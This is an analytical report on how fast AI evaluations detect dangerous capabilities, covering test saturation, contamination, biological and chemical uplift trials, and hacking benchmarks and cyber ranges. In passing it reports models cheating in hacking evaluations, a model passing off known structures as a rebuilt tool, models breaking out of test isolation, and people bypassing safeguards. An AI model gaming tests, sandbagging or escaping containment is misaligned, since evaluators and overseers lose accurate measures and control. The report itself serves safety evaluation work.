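Letting a model submit several answers, one after another, within a single attempt also raises its score. When McFadyen and colleagues did this, the share of tasks solved rose by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam compared with the first answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when models learned whether each answer was right and 9 when they didn't. The more realistic figure depends on the danger. Someone breaking into a computer usually finds out quickly whether an approach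 has worked, but someone following a laboratory procedure may wait much longer.

Even a thorough evaluator can use only the methods available at the time of the test. Users may find better prompts and tools after a release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests adding a margin for these improvements or treating results as valid for a limited time. Users can also combine models, such as one that is good at ideas and another that is good at details, and testing each model alone will not show what the pair can do. Even without new techniques, users can do more as token prices fall, because an attack that takes a billion tokens becomes cheaper.

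### When a test runs out of hard tasks

Evaluators learn little from a test once models solve nearly all of it. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR needs failures to locate that point. If a model succeeds at almost everything in the test, the crossing point lies somewhere beyond the longest tasks, and METR can't reliably tell a horizon of 20 hours from one of 100. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly better than earlier models, but that nobody could say by how much, or whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

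A saturated test can show that a model has passed one level of capability, but not how close it is to the next. It also can't rule out a more severe danger, because nothing in it is hard enough to reveal one.

Harder tests take a long time to arrive. METR introduced its time-horizon measure in March 2025, and ten months later METR (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its February 2026 progress report, METR described the new set as nearly saturated. Much longer and more open-ended tasks followed in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AISI calculates from METR's results that horizons on software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate they grow about fivefold in ten months, so a test that takes ten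 months to build needs tasks about five times as long as the old test's to be equally useful when it is released.

People still have to do much of the work of testing models. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks so that it knows how long they take, and a 40-hour task takes each of them a working week. AISI has timed experts on a little over a third of its hacking tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. Models can't yet take over designing the tests. When METR asked them to invent new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

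One stopgap is to cap the number of tokens a model can use in a test. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the Institute keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens for tracking trends because models do so well without it that the Institute can't calculate their time horizons. The cap keeps old and new results comparable, but the absolute figures are too low to use as safety limits.

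### When a model has seen the answers

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. A contaminated score may be too high to serve as a lower bound on what the model can do, because the model may be repeating an answer it couldn't have worked out. OpenAI built a new hacking test for Astra because it was worried about contamination. McFadyen and colleagues raise a similar concern about their newer models and the public FrontierMath problems.

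A milder version of this problem occurs when a model is trained on tasks that only resemble the test. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of METR's longer tasks involved hacking or machine learning, which companies were deliberately training their models to do. Only 14 tasks were in the relevant range at the time, so one or two extra successes noticeably raised a model's time horizon. The post doesn't claim that companies were aiming at METR's graph. Such training may really make a model better at those tasks, but its score is then a poor guide to its ability at other tasks.

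Contamination can cause a false alarm, because a model can score well from memory without having the ability being tested. It can also hide a real improvement, because a model that already scores well has little room to score better when it gains the ability. And a decision-maker who doesn't want to act on a genuine warning can dismiss it by blaming the score on contamination.

The usual defence is to keep tasks private. METR tests open-weight models only through computing providers that retain none of the data, and *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls for test materials to be kept secure and maintained so that developers can't game them. But outsiders can't check whether private tasks are any good. Keeping tasks private also doesn't stop models from cheating during a test, and AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

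### Days, weeks and months

In a few days, an evaluator can run automated tests and compare a new model with older ones. METR's time-horizon test, which has about 1,000 runs, would in theory take one day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks. METR first has to learn how the model behaves and choose a scaffold using a small practice set. It then has to restart runs that break and have people review suspicious successes. An evaluator with three days would have to drop much of this work, including the elicitation. METR also has too few staff to test every important model and skips some releases.

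Evaluators who have a couple of weeks can bring in outside experts and improve how they elicit the model's abilities when the first results look odd. Studies in which people rehearse much of an attack, some with the model and some without, need far more time and money. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers can run these studies for every model and suggests running them periodically, then applying the findings to comparable models.

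Investigations inside a company also take months. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, recounts how METR spent 11 weeks interviewing Anthropic's staff and examining its internal test scores and information about how it trains its models. In August, Anthropic had said it didn't believe its models could yet compress two years of AI progress into one. METR estimated that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A quick test of a single model could not have produced that estimate. But the results of such slow work soon go out of date, because at AISI's faster rate for hacking, time horizons would grow three- to fourfold in 11 weeks.

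### The case for cheap tests

Some developers run cheap automated tests throughout training, which leaves almost no gap between tests. These tests can start before a model is able to answer questions sensibly, because developers can measure its perplexity, or how well it predicts the next piece of a technical text. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves money by ending tests whose results are stable and continuing those that are still uncertain. AISI also thinks heavy elicitation of today's models could be an inexpensive way to forecast what later models will do.

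Cheap tests are least reliable near a threshold, where a small rise in score could mean a large rise in danger. The Frontier Model Forum says developers can't yet reliably predict real-world ability from benchmark gains, and old benchmarks may not measure a new kind of skill, such as operating a computer, at all. Low token limits also cut off the longest tasks, which understates the abilities of the newest models most. A correction based on last year's models would therefore probably be too small for this year's.

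On this evidence, a high score on a cheap test is a good reason to investigate further, but evaluators have little reason to stop after a low score unless the model is far below the threshold. A surprisingly low score may justify a closer look, because the test may be broken or the model may be holding back. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones and to define the smallest token limit that still gives an informative result, but it lists the prediction problem as an open question.

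## Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

Making a weapon that could kill thousands of people takes knowledge, materials, practical skill and time, and an AI model supplies mostly knowledge. An evaluator has to judge how much this helps someone who still lacks the rest, but can't let people try to build a weapon to find out. Evaluators use substitute tests instead, which range from written questions that take hours to laboratory trials that take months. The slower tests are more realistic, but developers release better models while the tests are still running.

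### The thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle to new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities, which could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

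OpenAI's High threshold, meaningful help for a novice in creating a known threat, is close to CB-1. Its Critical threshold differs from CB-2 because a model can reach it by enabling an expert to develop a new threat, even if the model could not replace that expert. Google DeepMind's critical level concerns attackers with low to medium resources, so it is closer to CB-1 than to CB-2, but it also covers radiological and nuclear attacks.

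The lower thresholds are easier to test because evaluators can run uplift trials with beginners. A model's proposals for new weapons are harder to assess because evaluators have no known correct answers to compare them with, and only a few people in the world are qualified to judge them.

### From written questions to expert probing

Tests made up of written questions take hours to run. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. Experts, meaning people with PhDs or similar experience, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the experts in biology in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best model's score was about 60% higher than theirs. By late 2025, every frontier model AISI tested also beat the experts on questions about fixing experiments that had gone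 wrong. Models had begun to beat them in mid-2025 on such questions that included a photograph from the laboratory.

A score like this shows that a model can answer questions about the subject correctly, but not that a beginner would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or manage to carry out the advice. Now that models score well above the experts, a still higher score is also weak evidence that the danger has grown.

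Long-form and agent tasks take days and test whether a model can do a piece of work. AISI has models write complete laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment), which other models grade out of ten. A score below five means the protocol lacks something essential. AISI checked the grading by having people carry out some of the protocols in a laboratory. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. In another AISI test, agents became able to find the genetic sequences they needed for a common laboratory tool, but still struggled to join them in the right order.

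SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports a similar split. On well-documented procedures, agents matched or beat PhD biologists who could also program, but the agents' results were mixed on tasks that required biological creativity. Tests like these come closer to real work than questions do, but each covers a single step, done on a computer, with the goal already set. They don't test whether someone can obtain materials, work with their hands or decide which step comes next.

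Expert probing takes weeks. Specialists question a model, or work through a project with it, and judge whether its advice would be useful. They can notice bad judgement that a marking scheme would miss, but they are scarce and may disagree, and repeating the exercise for each new version of a model is expensive. Anthropic depends on this method for CB-2. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, most of Anthropic's case rests on the model's failure to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice in sessions with experts and non-experts. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of was dated 28 May 2026 and used an earlier model. Anthropic therefore has few quick tests that could detect a change between rounds of probing.

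### What the uplift trials found

The most realistic public trial took place in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks, without teaching them the techniques. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Half the participants had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

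Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without. This difference was just short of statistical significance. The group with models also got further, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

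This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results make a threefold average gain from mid-2025 models unlikely, but they can't distinguish a modest gain from none.

Trials on paper or on a computer have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With models, the novices' accuracy a little more than tripled, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Novices with models beat experts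 on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

One of the eight tests, a long virology exercise, showed no gain. Novices without models scored 58% and those with them 53%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, which may have left the models little to add. On many of the other tests, models alone did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to use them well.

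AISI found an effect of similar size for protocols, in this case written instructions for producing a virus. Non-experts who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (95% range 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues found no such link, and heavy users may have done better because they were more determined.

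The largest trial, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), covered all four types of weapon. In this study at Amazon, 527 non-experts wrote plans for imaginary attacks. Some had only a search engine, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts rated the plans without knowing which had been written with the model's help. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared both in plans written with the model from the start and in revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans showed the least uplift.

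Requiring an effect in both new and revised plans guards against false alarms, but it makes the trial less useful for early warning, because a model that helps with only one of the two can still help an attacker. In chemistry, the model improved the practical side of revised plans, such as avoiding the police, but not the science, and under the rule this did not count as material uplift.

The choice of comparison can also hide a growing danger. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection had a small group of novices plan the reconstruction of a virus, some with its Beam model and some with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. The study involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. This comparison is a reasonable way to measure what Beam's release would add. But if every developer compares its model with the last one released,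 each increase may look small while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. Anthropic avoids this problem for CB-2 by using a fixed comparison with 2023.

### Whether test scores predict real uplift

Hong and colleagues argue that strong scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much models help people in a laboratory. Experts write the questions in technical language, and they can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, which beginners often can't do. Written advice is also a poor way to learn manual skills, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less confident in them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

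The Amazon study also supports this view. Experts rated 69% of the chemical plans written with the model as containing expert-level instruction, yet the model produced no material uplift in chemistry. Good instructions may add little if people can find adequate ones elsewhere, or if some other step is the real obstacle.

However, AISI has shown that some protocols written by models work in practice, and Zhang and colleagues found large gains when people had hours to question several models. A lack of manual skill also doesn't explain every failure in Hong's trial. More than half of the people without models managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it takes manual skill. Participants with models struggled more with assembling DNA, partly because the models gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents.

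The disagreement is therefore about which obstacle stops most people. If it is a lack of manual skill, better models will help only slowly, and high scores will continue to exaggerate the danger. If it is mistakes in the model's advice, uplift could rise quickly once models stop making them, even if users become no more skilled. The DNA task suggests that mistaken advice is the obstacle in at least part of the work, and models have improved a lot since August 2025. The trial is therefore good evidence that scores overstated uplift in mid-2025, but weak evidence that they still do.

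### The first precautionary designations

In May 2025, with this argument still unsettled, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections it calls ASL-3. Its *System card* (2025) reported that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the lower of its capability thresholds for weapons. The protections include filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and tighter security for the model's parameters. Anthropic had tested the model with questions, virology tasks, probing by experts, and a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, the notable uplift in that trial contributed to the decision to use ASL-3, although trials of this kind had until then involved as few as eight to ten people.

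Two months later, OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no firm evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

Both decisions count as early warning because in each case the finding reached people with authority over the release, and they had protections in place on the day the model came out. The warning probably also came before the danger itself. Hong's laboratory trial, which included Opus 4, still showed no clear uplift when its results appeared in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic's decision. Anthropic "could not rule out" the capability in Opus 4, and more than a year later it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training. If models actually gained the capability somewhere between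 those two assessments, the lead time was anything from almost nothing to a year or more.

The rule deserves more credit than the tests, because under Anthropic's policy at the time, uncertainty alone was enough to trigger the heavier protections. A developer that required proof of uplift would have released the same models without them. But people outside the companies learned of each decision only when the product launched.

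The protections have made misuse harder but have not prevented it. AISI tested two systems released six months apart and found a way around the biological safeguards of both. Bypassing the first system's safeguards took an expert ten minutes, and bypassing the second's took more than seven hours. In Zhang's trial, which mostly used models from before the new protections, 90% of the participants who had access to models reported no difficulty getting past safeguards.

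### Where the newest models stand

Anthropic's recent models are all above the lower threshold, and the company says that none has reached the higher one, CB-2. It has become less confident that its models fall short of CB-2. For Mythos 5, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. It again found, with "some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2.

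On 26 May 2026, before the Mythos 5 results came out, Anthropic revised the higher threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers to make new weapons, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 comes very close to the old wording. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version covers only replacing experts and leaves out other ways a model could make new weapons easier to develop.

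Anthropic has a fair case for the change, because the new definition names a team, a budget and a point of comparison, which gives evaluators a better idea of what to test. But a model can greatly speed up a weapons programme before it can replace the programme's best scientist. If Anthropic had kept the old wording as an alert threshold below the new one, Mythos 5 would probably have crossed it, and everyone would have known how to interpret the result.

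*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* similarly proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. The post points out that Anthropic already takes precautions against CB-2 dangers while saying that its models fall short of that level. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains one of these precautions. The company at first blocked almost all biology questions in its public Fable 5 model because skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. It has since loosened those restrictions.

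Evidence from actual misuse has also begun to appear. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that an Anthropic study describes several cases in which scientific researchers used the company's models for biological weapons work. Such cases show that the threat is real, but they don't show how much the models helped, and a developer finds them only after the misuse has started.

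### Biological design tools

Besides chatbots, specialised AI models trained on proteins or genes instead of ordinary text also matter here. Scientists use them, for example, to design a protein with a given shape. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black recall that the field used to expect chatbots to "raise the floor" by helping novices, and specialised tools to "raise the ceiling" by letting experts do new things. They argue that agents able to write software undermine this division, because an agent could modify or build a specialised tool for someone who couldn't do so alone.

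Developers of these tools have fewer safeguards to choose from. As *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains, a biological model can't assess a user's intent or refuse a request. Its developer can restrict access to it, keep the details of how it works private, or leave dangerous data out of its training. Two studies by teams that included AISI researchers, both released on 26 October 2026, tested how well such measures work.

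The first, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), asked four AI agents to rebuild parts of three published tools. Each agent had twelve hours, one graphics processor, the original training data and no internet access. It received either the full paper about the tool or only the abstract. An agent succeeded if its version matched the original on one main measure of quality.

All four agents matched the simplest tool, a molecule-design program whose code has never been public. On the second tool, which designs protein sequences, Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than the original even when given only the abstract, and Kimi K3 reached 92% of the original's score with the full paper. None clearly rebuilt the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appeared to have done so, had submitted a list of known structures instead of a working model. Attempts cost between $13 and $31 on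 average.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues found some signs that the agents remembered published code for the two open tools. A tool that does well on one measure may also be worse on others, and a real attacker might struggle to obtain the training data. Even so, the study weakens the case for relying on restricted access. If an agent can rebuild a simple tool from a published description, publishing the description may give others the ability that the developer meant to withhold.

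In the second study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of several sizes with and without data on viruses. The filtered models were worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but about as good at everything else, and filtering made more difference in larger models. However, further training on the missing data restored the ability, at a cost of about $80 in computing time for the largest model. An evaluator who tests only the published version of such a model would therefore underestimate what a capable user could make it do.

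Testing each product separately has a similar weakness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent and a biological tool may together have abilities that neither shows alone. It is unclear who is responsible for finding these abilities, since one company usually makes the agent and a university or a different company makes the tool.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

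Evaluators outside government can test little of what matters most for nuclear weapons. The important design knowledge is classified, so a company can't write realistic questions or mark the answers without government help, and officials can't publish the results in any detail. Anthropic's current weapons thresholds don't mention nuclear or radiological weapons.

The Amazon study shows the limits of unclassified testing. Its nuclear scenario concerned smuggling material across a border, and the model gave no meaningful uplift. Even a much stronger result would not have shown whether the model could help design a weapon. Obtaining material is also a bigger obstacle for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, so extra knowledge is less useful to most attackers.

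The Amazon model gave material uplift in only one category, radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters before wider release, and when the test was repeated, the uplift was below the threshold. Radiological weapons would usually kill far fewer people than an engineered epidemic, which may be why evaluators give them less attention. But this was the only one of these trials to test for this kind of uplift, so other developers' models may have given similar help without anyone noticing.

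### How soon evaluators would flag a new danger

The estimates below are judgements based on these cases. They apply to a large developer that tests its models before release, and a precautionary warning counts as a flag.

| Danger | Time from a testable model to a first flag | Who learns first | Chance of a flag before public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for beginners with known chemical or biological weapons | 1–2 weeks | The developer | About 90% |
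| Replacing scarce experts in making new ones | 1–2 months | The developer and its outside experts | About 60% |
| Radiological weapons | 1–6 months | The developer, if it tests for this | About 40% |
| Biological design tools, alone or with agents | 3–12 months | Researchers, then the public | About 20% |
| Nuclear weapon design | Unknown | Government specialists | No public basis for an estimate |

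The first figure is high because leading models already outscore the experts on quick tests, and developers now assume the capability is present unless they can show otherwise. Some of these flags will be false alarms. A smaller developer with fewer testers, or one that compares its model only with existing open-weight models, is more likely to miss the danger or decide that it doesn't matter.

The second danger is harder to catch because the evidence comes from slow expert sessions and the threshold depends heavily on judgement. A developer could notice that a model is much more useful to weapons scientists and still conclude, as Anthropic has, that it could not replace one. The estimate for design tools is low because testing is occasional and often starts after a tool is published, when nobody can withdraw it.

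Proving real-world uplift takes much longer than raising a first warning. Hong and colleagues began their laboratory sessions in June 2025 and published in February 2026, almost eight months later. By then, developers had replaced the models the study had tested. Anyone who waits for such proof before acting will probably be warned about a model that is already in use.

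## Cyberattack

Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability much faster than its ability to help make a weapon, because a computer can check most of the results. If the task is to run code on a target machine, a program can confirm within seconds whether the code ran. The evaluator needs no volunteers or laboratory and can run many attempts at once. Biologists have to substitute a harmless virus for a dangerous one, but an evaluator can install an ordinary browser on an isolated machine and let the model attack it. The machine has to stay isolated, and that isolation failed when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

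An automatic check shows only that an attack worked on one target in one setting. It doesn't show whether a security team would have caught the intruder, or how much more a criminal could do with the model than without it. Evaluators have built more realistic tests to answer such questions, but these take longer to make.

### From puzzles to real software

The simplest tests are self-contained puzzles, each with a weakness the model must find and exploit. AISI sorts its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. Of the 70 in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest 18 are for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 usually require ten years' experience. According to AISI, models could solve only apprentice-level puzzles in 2023 and began to solve expert-level ones in 2025. Digital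 Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that by spring 2026 GPT-5.5 was passing 71.4% of the expert tasks in AISI's advanced set and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%. Puzzles are cheap to run and good for comparing models, but solving one demonstrates only a single skill, on a target that was certain to contain a weakness.

Exploit-writing tests measure whether a model can turn a given flaw in real software into a working attack. The best known, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to making it run any code, which would let an attacker take over the target. In July 2026 the strongest models reached the last stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, according to CAISI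 (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI reported Astra's perfect score less than six weeks later.

Astra scored 39% on the newer V8 flaws in OpenAI's replacement test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Contamination may explain part of the drop from 100%, but the newer flaws may also be harder. The lower score is still worrying, because Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and OpenAI reported that Astra found two undisclosed flaws during the test and used them in an attack. A model can't have memorised the answer to an unpublished problem, so finding new flaws is some of the best evidence against contamination.

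Cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many stages. It has to plan, recover from failures and keep track of what it has learned. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system, and the attack has seven steps. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests similar skills in ten long scenarios.

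The most realistic tests use current products in which nobody has planted a flaw. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular ran 226 such challenges, called FrontierCyber, on software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty were only roughly right. Evaluators looking for early warning may therefore be surprised if they expect a model to progress through the levels in order. Astra also found new flaws in a widely used database, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device.

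In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra broke out of the hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account. But Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. Irregular's browser challenge had one of the main protections switched off, so the flaw Astra found there would not have been enough to take over a browser with normal settings. The two findings are compatible if Astra needed experts to choose promising targets or guide its work, but OpenAI published too little about the experts' role to show whether it did.

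### How fast models are improving

In February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of how long it takes for the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete to double, from 8 months to 4.7. At the newer rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, rather than nearly tripling. The newer estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5 months. Lyptus Research, an outside group, reached a similar figure with the help of ten security professionals. Its estimate was 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

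Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the February trend, but AISI's puzzles were too easy to show by how much. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the low token limit AISI uses to compare models. AISI left open whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, but later results favour a faster trend. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GPT-5.6 Sol has since scored 27% and Astra 59%. An evaluator planning a testing schedule should therefore treat 4.7 months as the slow end of the plausible range.

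AISI made the estimate in February but did not publish it until May, by which time the two newer models had overtaken it. At the end of November, the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, drew on the same research to warn a parliamentary committee about AI, as ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported.

### The ranges fall

The two simulated attacks that Mythos Preview was the first to complete were The Last Ones, in April 2026, and Cooling Tower, by May.

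AISI made only ten attempts per model, so small differences mean little. Mythos Preview's successes on The Last Ones rose from three to six between checkpoints, but a model with a steady success rate of 45% would get each of those results about one time in six. A model's first completion of a range is firmer evidence, because a single genuine success shows that the model can do it.

Counting the steps a model completes gives earlier warning than counting how often it finishes the whole attack. On The Last Ones, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reached steps 11 and 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached 28.5. An evaluator who counted only finished attacks would see no difference between a model stuck at step 5 and one stuck at step 25. But steps vary in difficulty, and a model that stalls at one for months may complete several more once it gets past that step. AISI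 also can't tell from the step count whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep a long plan going.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route through its network. AISI told the models to gain administrator control of the research section and gave them no further guidance.

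On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that both models had succeeded in every completed run. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with one further run cut short by an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Twelve successes in 12 runs are informative despite the small sample, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve this only about one time in twenty.

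| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs solved | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

The models also formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges, and it thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed.

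Zero Energy worked poorly as an early warning. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every one, so the completion rate gave no sign that a solution was close. AISI's forecast was also wrong, although the Institute has more experience with these tests than almost anyone. Evaluators would do better to start on the next range before a model solves the current one than to rely on a guess about when that will happen.

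### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to what it detects. AISI also had to switch off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in, although they still had no login details. These weaknesses made Zero Energy easier to attack than a well-run network of the same design.

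Some other omissions probably made the range harder to attack than an ordinary company's network. Zero Energy has no forgotten old machines, for example, and no staff who make mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Real companies also tend to rely on cloud services, which the range doesn't have, so these results don't show how a model would do against them. AISI adds that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' performance.

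The lack of a security team is the most important gap. Haigh warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Irregular's results suggest he may be right to separate evasion from breaking in. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at most things, but on Irregular's short evasion tasks it scored 52% and the older model scored 51%. The whole set of short tasks has only 22 items, so this is thin evidence that models are learning to hide more slowly than they are learning to break in.

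Speed may matter as much as stealth. If a security team were alerted at the start of an attack and needed a full day to investigate and shut the intruder out, it would stop a typical run by GPT-6 Astra but would be too late for a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A range with working defenders could test directly whether they respond in time. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its tests, and it now plans a version of Zero Energy with two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

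Attacks on real organisations provide evidence that cyber ranges can't, but only after the harm has begun. ITPro reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Either attackers are using AI more or victims are more aware of it. The count doesn't show which models the attackers used or how many of the attacks would have failed without them.

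### Astra's path from suspicion to public evidence

Astra is the best-documented case in any category of an evaluator finding a new level of danger, with dates that show who learned what and when.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time from the public warning |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI deploys its first model treated as High for cyberattack | About 6 months before |
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it can't rule out Critical for Astra | 1 day before |
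| 7 August | OpenAI announces this | 0 |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | 25 days after |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins the release | 27 days after |
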